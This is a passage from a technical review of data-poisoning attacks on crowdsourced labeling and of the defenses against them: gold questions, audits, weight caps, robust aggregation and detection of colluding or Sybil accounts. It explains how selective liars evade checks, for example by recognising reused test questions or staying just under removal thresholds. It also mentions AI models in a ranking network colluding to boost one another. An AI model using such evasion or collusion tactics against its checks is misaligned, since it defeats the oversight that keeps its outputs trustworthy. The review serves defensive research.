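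This is consistent with a planned final betrayal but doesn't prove that the sellers planned one. A seller who falls ill or loses a supplier may also serve customers badly for a few weeks, collect complaints and give up. In an earlier version of the paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu say later complaints arrive faster because sellers make less effort once their reputation is damaged and they have less to protect.

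The earlier version also describes sellers who buy a reputation by collecting favorable feedback as buyers before they start selling. Paying promptly for a few cheap items is weak evidence that someone will ship an expensive one. But the model predicts that better sellers gain more from buying a reputation, so the practice isn't necessarily a sign of fraud.

Reputation seems to improve the behavior of people who intend to stay. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied a change on eBay that made reports about sellers more accurate. They conclude that the market improved mainly because existing sellers behaved better, and they found no increase in sellers leaving. This effect doesn't carry over to an attacker who wants the corrupted result more than future business.

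### When nobody complains

Some crowdsourcing systems also update their estimate of each worker's quality as answers come in. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Dynamic Crowdsourcing* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on this kind of online learning. Qiu, Squicciarini and colleagues track workers' reliability by comparing their answers with known correct ones and with other workers' answers.

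The same dilemma about memory arises here. If a platform converts beta scores into log-odds weights, a worker with 98 accepted answers has a weight of 4.60. After the platform detects lies in the next ten answers, the weight is still 2.20, more than 1.5 times that of an honest worker who is right 80% of the time. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same worker starts at 2.40, and five detected lies reduce the weight to 0.30. Five honest answers then raise it to 0.92.

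These numbers depend on the platform catching the lies. A buyer who pays for a camera and receives an empty box knows that the deal was bad, whatever the seller's reputation. Labeling has no equivalent of this buyer. If a platform scores workers by comparing them with one another, the closest thing to a complaint is a disagreement with the consensus, and a lie that wins the vote becomes the consensus. Cheaters in Kerr and Cohen's market had about two weeks before the first complaints, but a worker whose lies win the vote may never draw one.

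Forgetting and fluctuation penalties also look for change over time, which a camouflaged worker can avoid. A worker who steadily lies about one item in 20 has the same record this month as last month, and a score that tracks only time can't detect which items the lies concern. A marketplace can limit value imbalance by weighting deals by price, but labels have no prices, and the platform usually doesn't know which labels an attacker wants to change.

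Without complaints, a platform needs other evidence about individual answers, such as gold questions or an audit by a trusted expert. If that evidence arrives late, a platform that has stored all the answers can still remove a dishonest worker's answers and recompute every label, whereas a cheated buyer in a marketplace may have lost the money for good. Recomputing works well for a dataset that nobody has used yet, but it is less useful for a navigation app, where drivers have already taken detours based on the wrong labels.

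## Can hidden test questions catch a worker who lies selectively?

The platform already knows the answers to gold questions, so workers can't raise their scores on them by outvoting other workers. But those scores cover only the gold questions, and a camouflaged worker lies about only a few items. Catching the lies therefore depends mostly on how many of those items are gold questions.

### Admitting, paying, weighting and removing workers

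Figure Eight, a labeling marketplace formerly called CrowdFlower, gave new workers a quiz of ten gold questions by default, as Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) describe in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*. After the quiz, each page of ten tasks included one gold question. To count as trusted, workers had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% right.

If a platform tests workers only at the start, they can pass the test and then start lying. *The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports that combining an initial test with regular later tests kept quality significantly higher than either alone. Warnings and bonuses improved quality further.

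In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose the safer of two AI responses, and paid a bonus of half the base pay to anyone who got two gold questions right. For half of the people, the gold questions looked like all the others. Those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on seven further questions, and the rest were 81.1% accurate. The other half got attention checks, which were the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular response. Those who passed both checks were 90.3% accurate on the further questions, and the rest were 83.3% accurate. This gap is smaller, but with so few people the difference between the two gaps could be chance.

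An attention check shows only that the worker is reading. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech labeling, one annotator passed the checks but had an average kappa of 0.13 with the other annotators on one of the two questions. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

Some platforms also keep a trust score for each worker, as Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) note in *The Alignment Illusion*. If the score is the share of gold questions the worker answered correctly, a platform can use it as the accuracy p in the weight ln(p/(1 − p)). Doing so stops the chain reaction described earlier, but it doesn't reduce the weight of an attacker who answers the gold questions honestly.

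Large AI labeling projects remove people who fail checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected human preferences between AI responses, removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks. During training, 9.4% of their tasks were attention tests, and each group of 500 annotators could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of these tests. In *Play Favorites* (2025), other annotators redid the work of anyone who repeatedly failed. Such care isn't the norm in research. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) surveyed papers in which people evaluate long AI-written texts and found that only 6% filtered out bad data and only 22% reported any quality-control procedure.

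### How many questions does it take?

A worker who corrupts 2% of items at random and answers the rest correctly has a 0.98ⁿ chance of getting all n gold questions right. The table shows how often this worker passes.

| Pass mark | 10 gold questions | 100 gold questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82% | 13% |
| 95% | 82% | 98% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99.99% |

With a hundred test questions, the platform usually catches this worker, but only if it allows no mistakes. That is too strict, because an honest worker who is right 80% of the time would answer even ten questions without a mistake on only 11% of attempts.

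At Figure Eight's default pass mark of 70%, the honest worker passes a ten-question quiz 88% of the time. If the same worker corrupts 2% of items, their accuracy drops to 78.4% and they pass 85% of the time. Both are more likely to pass a longer test, because it measures accuracy more precisely and both workers' accuracy is above 70%. With a hundred questions, the honest worker passes over 99% of the time and the dishonest one 98%.

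### Gold questions about the wrong items

The calculation is much worse for the platform if the lies don't fall at random. Suppose the attacker lies about every tweet that mentions a certain company and answers everything else correctly. If a share g of the gold questions mention the company, the attacker passes n of them without error with probability:

pass = (1 − g)ⁿ

If 2% of the gold questions mention the company, the results are the same as before. If only 0.2% do, the attacker passes a test of 100 gold questions 82% of the time. If none do, the attacker always passes, even with 10,000 questions.

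Gold questions measure a worker's average accuracy on the gold distribution, the mix of items from which the platform draws its tests. The items the attacker wants to corrupt form the target distribution. A good score on gold questions is evidence of accuracy on target items only if the worker treats both alike, which a camouflaged worker doesn't.

The usual advice on choosing gold questions makes the mismatch worse. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, gold questions should have near-certain answers and follow the same distribution as the other items. These aims conflict whenever the work includes hard items. Their method selects the comparisons where a reward model, which is trained to score AI outputs, assigns the highest probability to the preferred response. In their experiment, that probability was above 99.99% for both gold questions. In the optimized attacks described earlier, the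 malicious accounts lie mostly on items where honest workers disagree, so they would rarely lie on gold questions like these. Chen and colleagues found that SubPac's accounts scored about as well as honest workers on average, even on gold questions drawn at random.

*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) describes a one-sided test. Native speakers judged whether texts were inappropriate, and each set of 50 included ten test texts that almost certainly were. The annotation counted as satisfactory if the speakers marked more than 95% of these test texts as inappropriate. Someone who called every text inappropriate would have passed, and so would someone who lied only about borderline texts. The project also had two people label each text and a third settle their disagreements.

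### Workers who recognize the test

Gold questions are expensive because an expert has to provide each answer and the platform pays workers to answer questions that add nothing to the dataset. Platforms therefore keep the gold set small and reuse it, so a gold question reaches many workers while an ordinary item reaches only a few. In *All That Glitters is Gold* (2018), Checco, Bates and Demartini showed that workers can tell the two kinds apart by sharing information about the questions they see. Their 2020 paper adds more experiments and countermeasures.

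The first model was of a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions, in which all workers cooperate. After 50 workers had joined, the group could recognize a gold question more than 99.9% of the time.

They then simulated the attack on the logs of a real job in which 336 workers classified political sentences. The simulated workers made an effort only on questions they believed to be gold. Their average accuracy on gold questions stayed above the 70% pass mark in every setting. When gold questions were scarce or each ordinary item needed few answers, the workers eventually finished in about a fifth of the original time. On a second, larger job, they saved about half their time.

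These results assume that every worker takes part. If only 10% do, Checco and colleagues estimate that the time saved is negligible, because by the end of the job those workers can learn at most what the whole crowd would learn in the first tenth of it. A malicious minority would therefore recognize fewer gold questions, at least in a small job.

The researchers also tested how real people would use such a tool. In three experiments with 244 workers in total, the tool marked all the gold questions, some of them, or none. Workers who saw all of them marked spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the rest. After the first three pages, their accuracy on ordinary questions was 92%, compared with 64% for workers without the tool. This gap is suspiciously large, because workers in a pilot run had scored about 90% on the ordinary questions without help. The comparison group may have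 done unusually badly.

These workers wanted to get paid, which they could also do by answering properly. Someone who wants to corrupt the labels and can recognize the gold questions can answer those correctly and lie on ordinary items, since those lies don't affect the gold score. If no gold question covers the attacker's topic, the attacker doesn't need to recognize any.

Checco and colleagues consider several countermeasures, none of them both cheap and reliable.

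| Countermeasure | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| Raise the gold share from 4.4% to 12.4% | Adds an estimated 54% to the cost of the crowd work |
| Collect more answers per ordinary item | Costs more and seems to help little |
| Show the least-used gold question next | Made no significant difference in simulation |
| Keep fewer workers for longer | Needs better tasks or rewards, but may also improve quality |
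| Generate new gold questions by program | Needs careful design, and the questions must differ enough |
| Flag workers who answer ordinary items too fast | Can punish honest workers who are quick |
| Hide the technical differences between pages | Needs major changes to the platform |

The 54% estimate assumes that an expert costs more than four times as much as a crowd worker.

Retiring gold questions after a few uses addresses the problem more directly, since it removes the repetition that lets workers recognize them. The platform then has to pay for replacements, and new questions still don't help if they cover the wrong topic.

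### Checking the real work

A platform can have an expert check a random sample of a worker's finished answers to live tasks instead of writing test questions. The worker can't recognize the test, because the answers to check are chosen only after the worker has submitted them. The sample also has the same mix of topics as the worker's output, so if 2% of the answers are lies, about 2% of the checked answers will be lies too. With random spot checks, the first table therefore applies even to the worst case, where detection would otherwise be impossible.

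Hidden test questions take expert time, especially for preference data. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that on three of four preference datasets, it takes between 100 and 500 checked answers per annotator to tell a careful annotator from one who guesses on some of the items. This holds even for an ideal test based on how the whole population would vote. If an annotator produces 1,000 answers a week, a weekly check might cover a few hundred of them. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts label the data in the first place.

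Detecting lies about preferences takes so many checks because honest people disagree. If 60% of people prefer one response, an honest annotator and an honest expert agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected by chance. If every item is this close and an annotator reports the opposite of their real preference on 2% of them, their agreement with the expert falls to 51.92%, a drop no realistic audit could detect. When 95% of people prefer the same response, honest agreement is 90.5%, and each lie is much easier to detect. On the fourth dataset, where most preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

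Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a cheaper test, in which annotators label some items twice without being told. Someone who guesses will often contradict themselves, but a camouflaged worker who lies about a fixed topic will give the same false answer both times and look consistent.

### Can workers check one another?

Peer prediction avoids expert checks altogether by paying workers according to how well their answers match those of others. One common version subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

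reward = (1 if the two answers to an item match, otherwise 0) − (how often the two workers' answers to unrelated items match)

Two workers who call every smile real always match, but they also match on unrelated items, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. This scoring removes the reward for lazy agreement but barely penalizes selective lies. If the two labels are equally common, a worker who lies on 2% of items loses only 4% of the expected reward.

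Groups can also beat the formula by coordinating. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade one another's essays. If they all grade by length, their grades match and vary from essay to essay, and nobody has to read anything. The paper proves that no general peer-prediction method can rule out such a scheme being more attractive than honest work. It then compares two ways for a platform to reward answers that an expert doesn't check, using peer prediction or paying a fixed amount. For all the general methods examined, the fixed payment never needs more expert checks than peer prediction does.

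In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute how far this result extends. They cite simulations in which peer prediction motivated workers about as well as spot checks on 20% of tasks, if the workers were already making a reasonable effort. But their model assumes that workers truthfully report what they see, so it covers laziness but not sabotage. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, proves that a lone participant can't gain by deceiving, but leaves collusion as an open problem. Expert checks are the safer choice against a camouflaged group because the attackers can't influence the answers used to judge them.

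### Where to spend the expert's time

With random checks, the expert spends most of their time on items that nobody is attacking. A common alternative is to send the expert items with low agreement, which *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) recommends considering. This may miss the items on which a high reliability weight does harm. In the earlier example, one attacker outvoted four honest workers, but the item would have looked settled because four of the five workers agreed.

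A better defense against this attack would be to review any item whose result would change, or become a tie, if one worker's answer were removed. Each reviewed item would also serve as a gold question for everyone who answered it, and it would come from the part of the dataset where workers' weights decide the outcome.

The expert's workload depends on how many workers answer each item. With three answers per item from equally weighted workers who are each right 80% of the time, 48% of votes are split two to one, and the expert would have to review all of them. With 20 answers, only about 0.2% of items are that close. The rule can also miss an attack by several accounts if their false answer would still win after any one of them was removed. The platform would then have to test the effect of removing groups of workers, which flags more items.

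Testing accuracy by topic addresses the mismatch between gold and target items more directly, but it requires many test questions for each topic. In *ListQA* (2026), a set of factual questions for testing language models, a check of 481 finished questions across eight categories found errors in eight of the questions, or 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 3.2%). With about 60 questions checked per category, a category with no errors found could still have an error rate of nearly 5%.

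The audit also measured the dataset as a whole rather than each of its 44 annotators. Checking 60 answers from each annotator in each category would take about 21,000 checks. Checking the final labels by topic, and investigating individual annotators only where the error rate is high, takes far fewer.

The platform still has to choose the right topics to test. If an attacker lies about only one road, an audit that treats all traffic reports as a single category will probably miss the lies.

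## Which aggregation methods resist camouflaged workers in practice?

Gold questions and expert checks cost money for every answer they cover. A platform can also change how it combines answers, so that a good record gives a dishonest worker less power. Even the most robust methods in the comparison by Tahmasebian and colleagues lost some accuracy on targeted items. Other researchers have designed defenses specifically against attackers. Most of these defenses reduce the damage in experiments, but the attackers tested rarely knew about the defense.

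### Capping a worker's weight

The simplest defense is to cap each worker's weight. In the earlier example, an attacker with an estimated accuracy of 98% has a weight of 3.89 and outvotes four honest workers who are each right 70% of the time, because their weights add up to 3.39. A cap of 2.0 brings the attacker's weight below that total, so the true label wins.

The cap also applies to workers who really are right 98% of the time. Suppose each ordinary item has one such expert and four workers with 70% accuracy, and the attacker replaces the expert on each targeted item.

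| Cap | Who can outvote the 98% worker | Lie wins on a targeted item | Accuracy on an ordinary item |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 100% | 98.0% |
| 2.0 | All four others together | 76% | 97.7% |
| 1.0 | Any three of the others | 35% | 91.1% |

The loose cap lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, because four workers with 70% accuracy are all wrong on fewer than 1% of items. But it protects a targeted item only if all four honest answers are right, which happens 24% of the time. The tight cap gives the same results as majority voting and lowers accuracy by seven points. If every wrong label does equal harm, the loose cap is worth using when the attacker targets more than about 1.3% of items. The tight cap is better than the loose one only when the attacker targets more than about 14%.

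A cap can also stop the chain reaction described earlier, in which ten lies succeeded one after another. With a cap of 2.0, the attacker still flips the five targets that have two honest answers, but the attacker's weight can't grow any further, so the other five keep their true labels.

Some weighting rules already act like a cap. Berend and Kontorovich analyze one that weights each worker by estimated accuracy minus one half, so no weight can exceed 0.5. In this example, it reduces the attacker's weight from 4.6 honest votes to 2.4, which has the same effect as the cap of 2.0.

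The main weakness of a cap is that it applies to each account separately. An attacker with two accounts at the 2.0 limit has a combined weight of 4.0 and outvotes the four honest workers again.

### Taking the middle of the answers

For numerical answers, Fang and colleagues designed a defense called Median-of-Weighted-Average (MWA). It calculates worker weights in the same way as CRH but estimates each item differently:

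1. Sort the item's answers from lowest to highest and split the sorted list into groups.
2. Take the weighted average of each group.
3. Use the median of these averages as the estimate.

The method then updates the weights and repeats the steps until the results settle.

For example, nine honest workers report temperatures of 60, 61, 61, 62, 62, 63, 63, 64 and 66 degrees. An attacker with four times the weight of each honest worker reports 66, which raises the weighted average from 62.4 to 63.5. MWA with five groups splits the ten numbers into pairs, and the middle pair, 62 and 63, gives an estimate of about 62.5.

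Because the list is sorted, the group averages are already in order. With five groups, their median is the average of the middle fifth of the answers. A worker's weight doesn't affect where their answer falls in the list, so a good record helps an attacker only if their answer lands in the middle group. This removes most of the benefit of camouflage.

In tests by Fang and colleagues, MWA and their other defense, described below, both reduced the error, but MWA didn't eliminate it. On the Weather dataset of temperature forecasts for US cities, MWA had an average squared error of 14.57 when 30% of the workers were malicious, which corresponds to a typical shift of 3.8 degrees.

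Fang and colleagues explain that a larger malicious share puts more malicious workers in each group. This doesn't quite fit an attack with extreme numbers, since sorting puts those in the outer groups. More likely, many high numbers at the end of the list change which answers are in the middle. If 30% of the answers are malicious and all are very high, the middle fifth of the list runs from the 57th to the 86th percentile of the honest answers. For normally distributed answers with equal weights, this raises the estimate by about 0.58 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 when 10% are malicious.

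An attacker who knew about MWA could do better by placing a heavily weighted answer at the top edge of the middle group. But with 10% malicious answers, that edge can't be higher than the 67th percentile of the honest answers, or 0.43 standard deviations above their center. The worst case on a single item is therefore between 0.14 and 0.43 standard deviations, no matter how good the attacker's record is.

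A drawback of MWA is that it discards most of the answers. If honest errors are normally distributed with the same spread for every worker, MWA needs about 39% more answers from a large crowd than a plain average does to reach the same precision. MWA also adds little for items with two labels, where it is close to majority voting. Sorting puts all the 0s before all the 1s, so the middle group usually contains the majority's label.

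### Removing suspicious workers

The other defense by Fang and colleagues, Maximize Influence of Estimation (MIE), removes workers before the final calculation. It scores each worker by how much the estimates change without them:

influence = (1/n) × Σ (estimate with everyone − estimate without this worker)²

Here n is the number of items the worker answered. The platform removes the workers with the highest scores and runs CRH on the rest.

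MIE had smaller errors than MWA in the tests, but it used more information, since it assumes the platform knows that an attack is under way and exactly how many workers are malicious. Fang and colleagues therefore don't consider the two directly comparable. A platform that overestimates the number of malicious workers throws out honest ones, and a platform that underestimates it keeps some attackers.

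The influence score may also miss camouflaged workers, because it averages the squared changes in estimates over all the items a worker answered. Suppose removing an honest worker changes each estimate by one point, for a score of 1. Removing a camouflaged worker changes the estimates for five targets by four points each and for 95 ordinary items by half a point each. The score is (5 × 16 + 95 × 0.25)/100, or about 1.04, almost the same as the honest worker's. The malicious accounts in the experiment rated only targeted items, so they had no ordinary items to lower their scores.

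Accounts that work together can also hide one another, because each looks less influential even though the attack does more damage. If one malicious rating and ten honest ratings have equal weight, the malicious one moves the estimate by 9% of its distance from the honest average, and removing it undoes the whole shift. Five identical malicious ratings move the estimate by 33% of that distance, but removing any one of them changes the estimate by less than 5% of the distance.

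*Robust Truth Discovery Against Data Poisoning in Mobile Crowdsensing* (Huang, Pan and Gong, 2019) removes workers with large estimated errors, so the platform doesn't need to know how many attackers there are. The method compares every pair of workers on the same items. The average difference between two workers' numbers equals the difference between their biases, because the unknown true values cancel out. The average squared difference is roughly the sum of their error variances if they err independently and have similar biases. The method uses these comparisons, and the assumption that the biases add up to zero, to estimate each worker's bias b and variance σ². It then drops everyone whose b² + σ² is above a threshold and runs CRH on the others.

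Huang and colleagues tested this method on temperatures in 30 US cities from 16 weather websites, with up to four malicious sources added. With a threshold of 5, the method was more accurate even under attack than plain CRH was without an attack, because it also removed some of the poorer websites. With four malicious sources, thresholds from 3 to 20 improved accuracy. Lower thresholds removed good websites and gave worse results than no defense, and a threshold of 50 removed no sources.

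The malicious sources in this test tried to spoil every temperature, so their errors were large throughout. An attacker who targets only a few cities would be harder to catch. Someone who is typically one degree off, but reports temperatures eight degrees too high for 5% of the cities, has an average squared error of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 64, or about 4.2. That is below the threshold of 5, so the attacker would not be removed.

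### Looking for accounts that work together

Another approach is to look for accounts that one person controls. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing* that real crowds aren't made up of independent workers, although most platforms treat them as if they were.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, group workers by how often they give the same answers. If two workers have n items in common, their similarity is:

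similarity = (share of same answers − share of different answers) × (2/(1 + 1.3⁻ⁿ) − 1)

The second factor, which is 0.13 for one common item and 0.86 for ten, keeps the method from relying on a few coincidences. The method merges the most similar workers into groups, then merges the most similar groups, and stops when the remaining groups are no more alike than a Sybil worker and an honest one are expected to be. It then scores each group on ten gold questions and removes the groups that do badly. Pooling the answers takes far fewer gold questions than testing every worker separately.

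In the simulations, 60 of the 100 workers were Sybils, who nearly always gave the same randomly chosen answer to each four-option question. Even when the honest workers were only 70% accurate, the method found all the Sybils, and 91% of the workers it flagged were Sybils. Final label accuracy rose from about 25% to at least 70%.

Camouflaged accounts would probably pass the gold test. If they answer 98% of items correctly, they are grouped with the most accurate honest workers, and that group passes. Yuan and colleagues say they don't focus on strategic attacks, which they think would take the attacker a lot of manual work. They suggest using other information, such as user profiles, to catch these attackers.

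Wang's TDSSA method, described in *Quality control and cost management in crowdsourcing*, targets Sybil workers who try to avoid detection. It disguises the gold questions, scores each worker on how much they behave like a Sybil, and uses the scores to decide who gets gold questions. It also gives suspected workers less influence. According to *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), TDSSA kept the combined labels accurate even under strategic attacks. But these attackers wanted to collect payment without doing the work, so they had no reason to answer nearly everything correctly and lie about a few chosen items.

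Shared mistakes are usually better evidence of coordination than shared correct answers, because two good workers agree most of the time anyway. But counting shared mistakes doesn't identify camouflaged workers. On items with two possible labels, two honest workers who are each right 80% of the time make the same mistake on about 4% of items. Two accounts that lie together on 2% of items and answer the rest correctly share only half as many mistakes, but all of their mistakes match, compared with only 20% for two honest workers.

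To detect accounts that share wrong answers, a platform needs to know which answers are wrong, but it counts lies that have won the vote as correct. Honest workers can also make the same mistakes on misleading items. And if each of an attacker's accounts has enough weight to win the vote alone, the attacker can use just one account to lie about each target, so that no two accounts share a lie.

*Fortytwo* (2025) applies a similar idea to a network of AI models that rank one another's responses. The system records how often each model ranks another in the top half, which should be about 50% by chance, and lowers the reputation of pairs with a much higher rate. A model whose reputation falls too low must again pass a test with known answers. If two models supported each other in only 2% of rounds, their rate would rise from 50% to 51%, which would be hard to notice. The rate would also be high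 for two models that both give good responses, even if they weren't colluding.

### Using a worker's history from other jobs

*RCTD* (Jin, Gong et al., 2024) uses the share of a worker's past tasks that clients approved. Approval rates tend to be too high, and a short record is weak evidence, so the method first lowers the rates, especially for workers with few tasks. Nine approvals out of ten count as 76%, and 180 out of 200 count as 86%. It then ranks the workers by adjusted rate and penalizes weights that would rank them very differently.

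On four datasets, this method was slightly more accurate than TDSSA in most settings and needed no gold questions. But the Sybil workers in the tests were at most 45% accurate. The tests also simulated approval rates from the honest workers' true accuracy in the same job, plus noise, so the rates were probably more informative than real ones.

An attacker with a long history of approved work would be near the top of the ranking, so the penalty would help keep their weight high. *RDPP-TD* (2025) also relies on reputation, and lists deliberate false data and collusion as threats. Any method that trusts workers because of their earlier jobs has to deal with attackers who did those jobs honestly to gain trust.

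### Estimating reliability for each kind of item

Camouflage works because honest answers on some items raise a worker's weight on others. A platform can prevent this by estimating each worker's accuracy separately for each topic. Someone who lies about every tweet that mentions a certain company then has a bad record on that topic, no matter how many other tweets they labeled correctly. Within the topic, the attacker always lies, and Dawid–Skene handles such workers well as long as they are a minority.

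However, each estimate then rests on far fewer answers. The average worker in the tweet dataset labeled 235 items. If that worker is 80% accurate, the standard error of their estimated overall accuracy is 2.6 points. Split among 20 topics, those 235 answers leave about 12 per topic, and the standard error rises to 12 points. About 7% of such workers would make no mistakes on a given topic, which gives them an infinite log-odds weight there. Matching the precision of the overall estimate on every topic would require each worker to label about 4,700 tweets.

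Platforms can reduce the noise by combining a worker's overall record with their record on the topic, for instance by counting overall accuracy as if it were 20 extra answers on the topic. But then the worker's answers on other topics again partly determine their weight on this one. An attacker with 98% overall accuracy who has lied about three items on a topic still has an estimated accuracy of 85% there. That gives them a weight of 1.75, about twice that of an honest worker who is right 70% of the time. Their weight doesn't fall below 0.5 until the platform has detected 12 lies.

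The topics also have to separate the tasks an attacker lies about from the tasks they answer honestly. If the platform has one category for all tweets about companies, an attacker can lie about one company and build a good record on the others.

### Using the content of the items

The item itself is another source of evidence. *Adversarial Learning from Crowds* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022) trains a classifier directly on the workers' labels and counts its prediction for each item as evidence alongside their answers. If the items are tweets, for example, a classifier trained on thousands of others may contradict a false label on one of them. But if the attacker mislabels every tweet on a subject, the classifier can learn to predict the false labels.

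Their method uses adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on inputs with small changes chosen to make it fail. This made the classifiers more accurate on altered inputs than earlier methods did, by 10% on average if the attacker had full access to the model and by 11% if not. The researchers distinguish these altered inputs from attacks in which workers submit false labels, so their results aren't evidence that the method protects against camouflaged workers.

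### Testing a defense on the wrong attack

A defense can do well in a test because it is strong or because the attacker prepared for something else.

| Defense | Attack used in the test | Did the attacker know the defense? |
|---|---|---|
| MWA and MIE | Numbers optimized against CRH or GTM | No |
| Removal by estimated error | Numbers optimized against plain CRH | No |
| Grouping by similar answers | Shared random answers | No, but the accounts varied some answers to hide the copying |
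| Ranking by past approval | Shared answers, at most 45% accurate | No, but the accounts varied some answers |
| Removal by likelihood ratio (described below) | Numbers optimized against the defense | Yes |

In the SubPac experiments described earlier, Dawid–Skene resisted the attack built for majority voting, but the attack built for Dawid–Skene did serious damage. Testing only against the first attack would have made Dawid–Skene look like an excellent defense.

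The same could be true of the defenses in the table. An attacker could get past MIE by answering more ordinary items, and past Huang and colleagues' filter by keeping their own average error just below the threshold. These changes might make the attack less damaging, which would still be a success for the defense, but the published tests don't measure how much damage would remain.

In *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, Zheng and colleagues did let the attacker respond to the defense. Their method is for systems with the privacy noise described earlier. For each number a worker sends, the method calculates the ratio of the likelihood that an attacker would send it to the likelihood that an honest worker would. It adds up the logarithms of these ratios for each worker, rescales the totals so the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and removes workers above a chosen cutoff.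 The defender chooses the rule expecting the attacker to see it and look for the most damaging numbers that still appear honest.

On the Emotion dataset with very strong privacy noise, the defense reduced the attack's total squared effect on the estimates by 182 for one type of noise and by 95 for another. This is better evidence than a test with an attack built for plain CRH, but the search finds only a local solution, so a better attack may exist. The rescaling also always gives some worker a score of 1, so with any cutoff below 1 the platform removes at least one person even when everyone is honest.

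The method would be hard to use for ordinary labeling. In a privacy system, the server knows what kind of noise honest workers add, so it can calculate how their numbers should be distributed. But a company that asks people to label tweets doesn't know in advance which mistakes honest workers will make.

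## What can be guaranteed against an attacker who adapts?

Tests on known attacks can't show how much harm an attacker who adapts to the defense could do. To find out, a platform has to work out the attacker's best response using game theory and mathematical proof.

### The platform moves first

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. In the bilevel attacks described earlier, the attacker leads and the aggregation method follows. A defender reverses these roles, so the platform commits to a rule for combining or auditing answers and the attacker picks the response that best serves its goal. The platform judges each rule by how well it performs against that response.

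If the attacker gains exactly what the platform loses, the platform can use minimax reasoning, choosing the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a platform can check only one of two items, and an attacker will corrupt one of them. The platform loses 45 from a false label on the first item and 5 from one on the second. If it always checks the first, the attacker corrupts the second and the loss is 5. If it checks the first with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%, the average loss is 4.5 whichever item the attacker corrupts. The attacker may know these probabilities, but must not find out in advance which item the platform will check.

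### How often to audit

An attacker who also has a reputation to lose is easier to deter. Let v be what the attacker gains from corrupting an item, L the value of the reputation they lose if caught, and a the share of answers that the platform audits at random. If the platform corrects the lies it catches, one lie brings the attacker on average:

gain = (1 − a)v − aL

This is negative when a is greater than v/(v + L). With v = 5 and L = 45, auditing just over 10% of answers is enough. An item worth 45 to the same attacker needs just over 50%.

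A platform that knows which items are valuable can audit those more often. If 950 items are worth 5 each and 50 are worth 45, about 120 audits deter lies about any of them. Without knowing which are which, the platform would have to audit about 500. It usually doesn't know which labels an attacker wants to change.

The formula covers a single lie. At an audit rate of 10%, an attacker who lies about ten items worth 5 each keeps 45 on average. The chance of getting caught at least once is 65%, but the attacker can lose the reputation only once, so the average loss is 29. The attacker therefore gains from ten lies, though not from one, and the platform would need to audit about 20% of answers to deter the ten lies. Alternatively, it can keep the audit rate at 10% and discard all of a worker's answers after catching one lie. The attacker then loses a net 12 on average from the ten lies.

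Audits deter less if they catch the lie after the attacker has profited. The required audit rate is then v/L, which is 11% for the item worth 5 and 100% for the item worth 45. An attacker who is about to abandon the account has an L of zero, so no audit rate below 100% deters them.

### Attackers who mirror honest workers

Without audits or other outside evidence, some damage is unavoidable. Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017), in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, prove a lower bound on this damage for every aggregation rule that uses only the answers and treats all accounts and items alike. They assume that items have two possible labels, that honest workers never make mistakes, and that the attackers know all the honest answers.

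The simplest case has one honest worker who labels 200 photographs correctly and one attacker who gives the opposite label every time. If the true labels were all reversed and the two people swapped accounts, the platform would receive the same answers, so its rule would return the same labels. Each label is wrong in one of the two cases, which makes 200 errors in total, so the rule gets at least 100 photographs wrong in one of them.

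With k accounts, the attackers can mirror up to k honest workers in this way and spoil at least half of the items that only those workers labeled. The damage depends on how the platform assigns work. If the same three workers label a batch of 200 photographs, three attackers can spoil at least 100. If the platform mixes the assignments, few photographs get all their honest answers from the same three people. When every item has r honest answers, k attackers can spoil at least half of k/r items under any assignment, with k/r rounded down before halving. For example, with three honest answers per item, 30 attackers can always spoil at least five items.

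This is a lower bound on the error, and common methods can do far worse. If there are more attackers than honest answers per item, and every attacker lies about every item, both majority voting and EM initialized with the majority's labels get every item wrong. With three honest answers per item, four attackers who can label the whole dataset are enough.

### A ceiling on the number of spoiled items

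Jagabathula and colleagues also prove an upper limit for their own method, which penalizes workers for the labels they choose. They tried two ways of setting the penalties. MV-Soft and MV-Hard, which Tahmasebian and colleagues tested, appear to use the same idea.

For each label given to a disputed item, the soft version splits a penalty of 1 equally among the workers who chose it. If four workers say owl and one says falcon, the owl voters get 0.25 each and the falcon voter gets 1. This works well against a few uncoordinated outliers. But if five attackers outvote three honest workers, the attackers get 0.2 each and the honest workers get 0.33 each. In one of the paper's examples, the soft version classifies every attacker as honest.

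The hard version gives the whole penalty to one worker on each side, chosen to spread penalties as evenly as possible across workers. Many honest workers can share the penalties for true labels, while a small group of attackers has to take all the penalties for false ones. The method then compares the two workers it penalized on each item and accepts the label from the one with fewer penalties overall.

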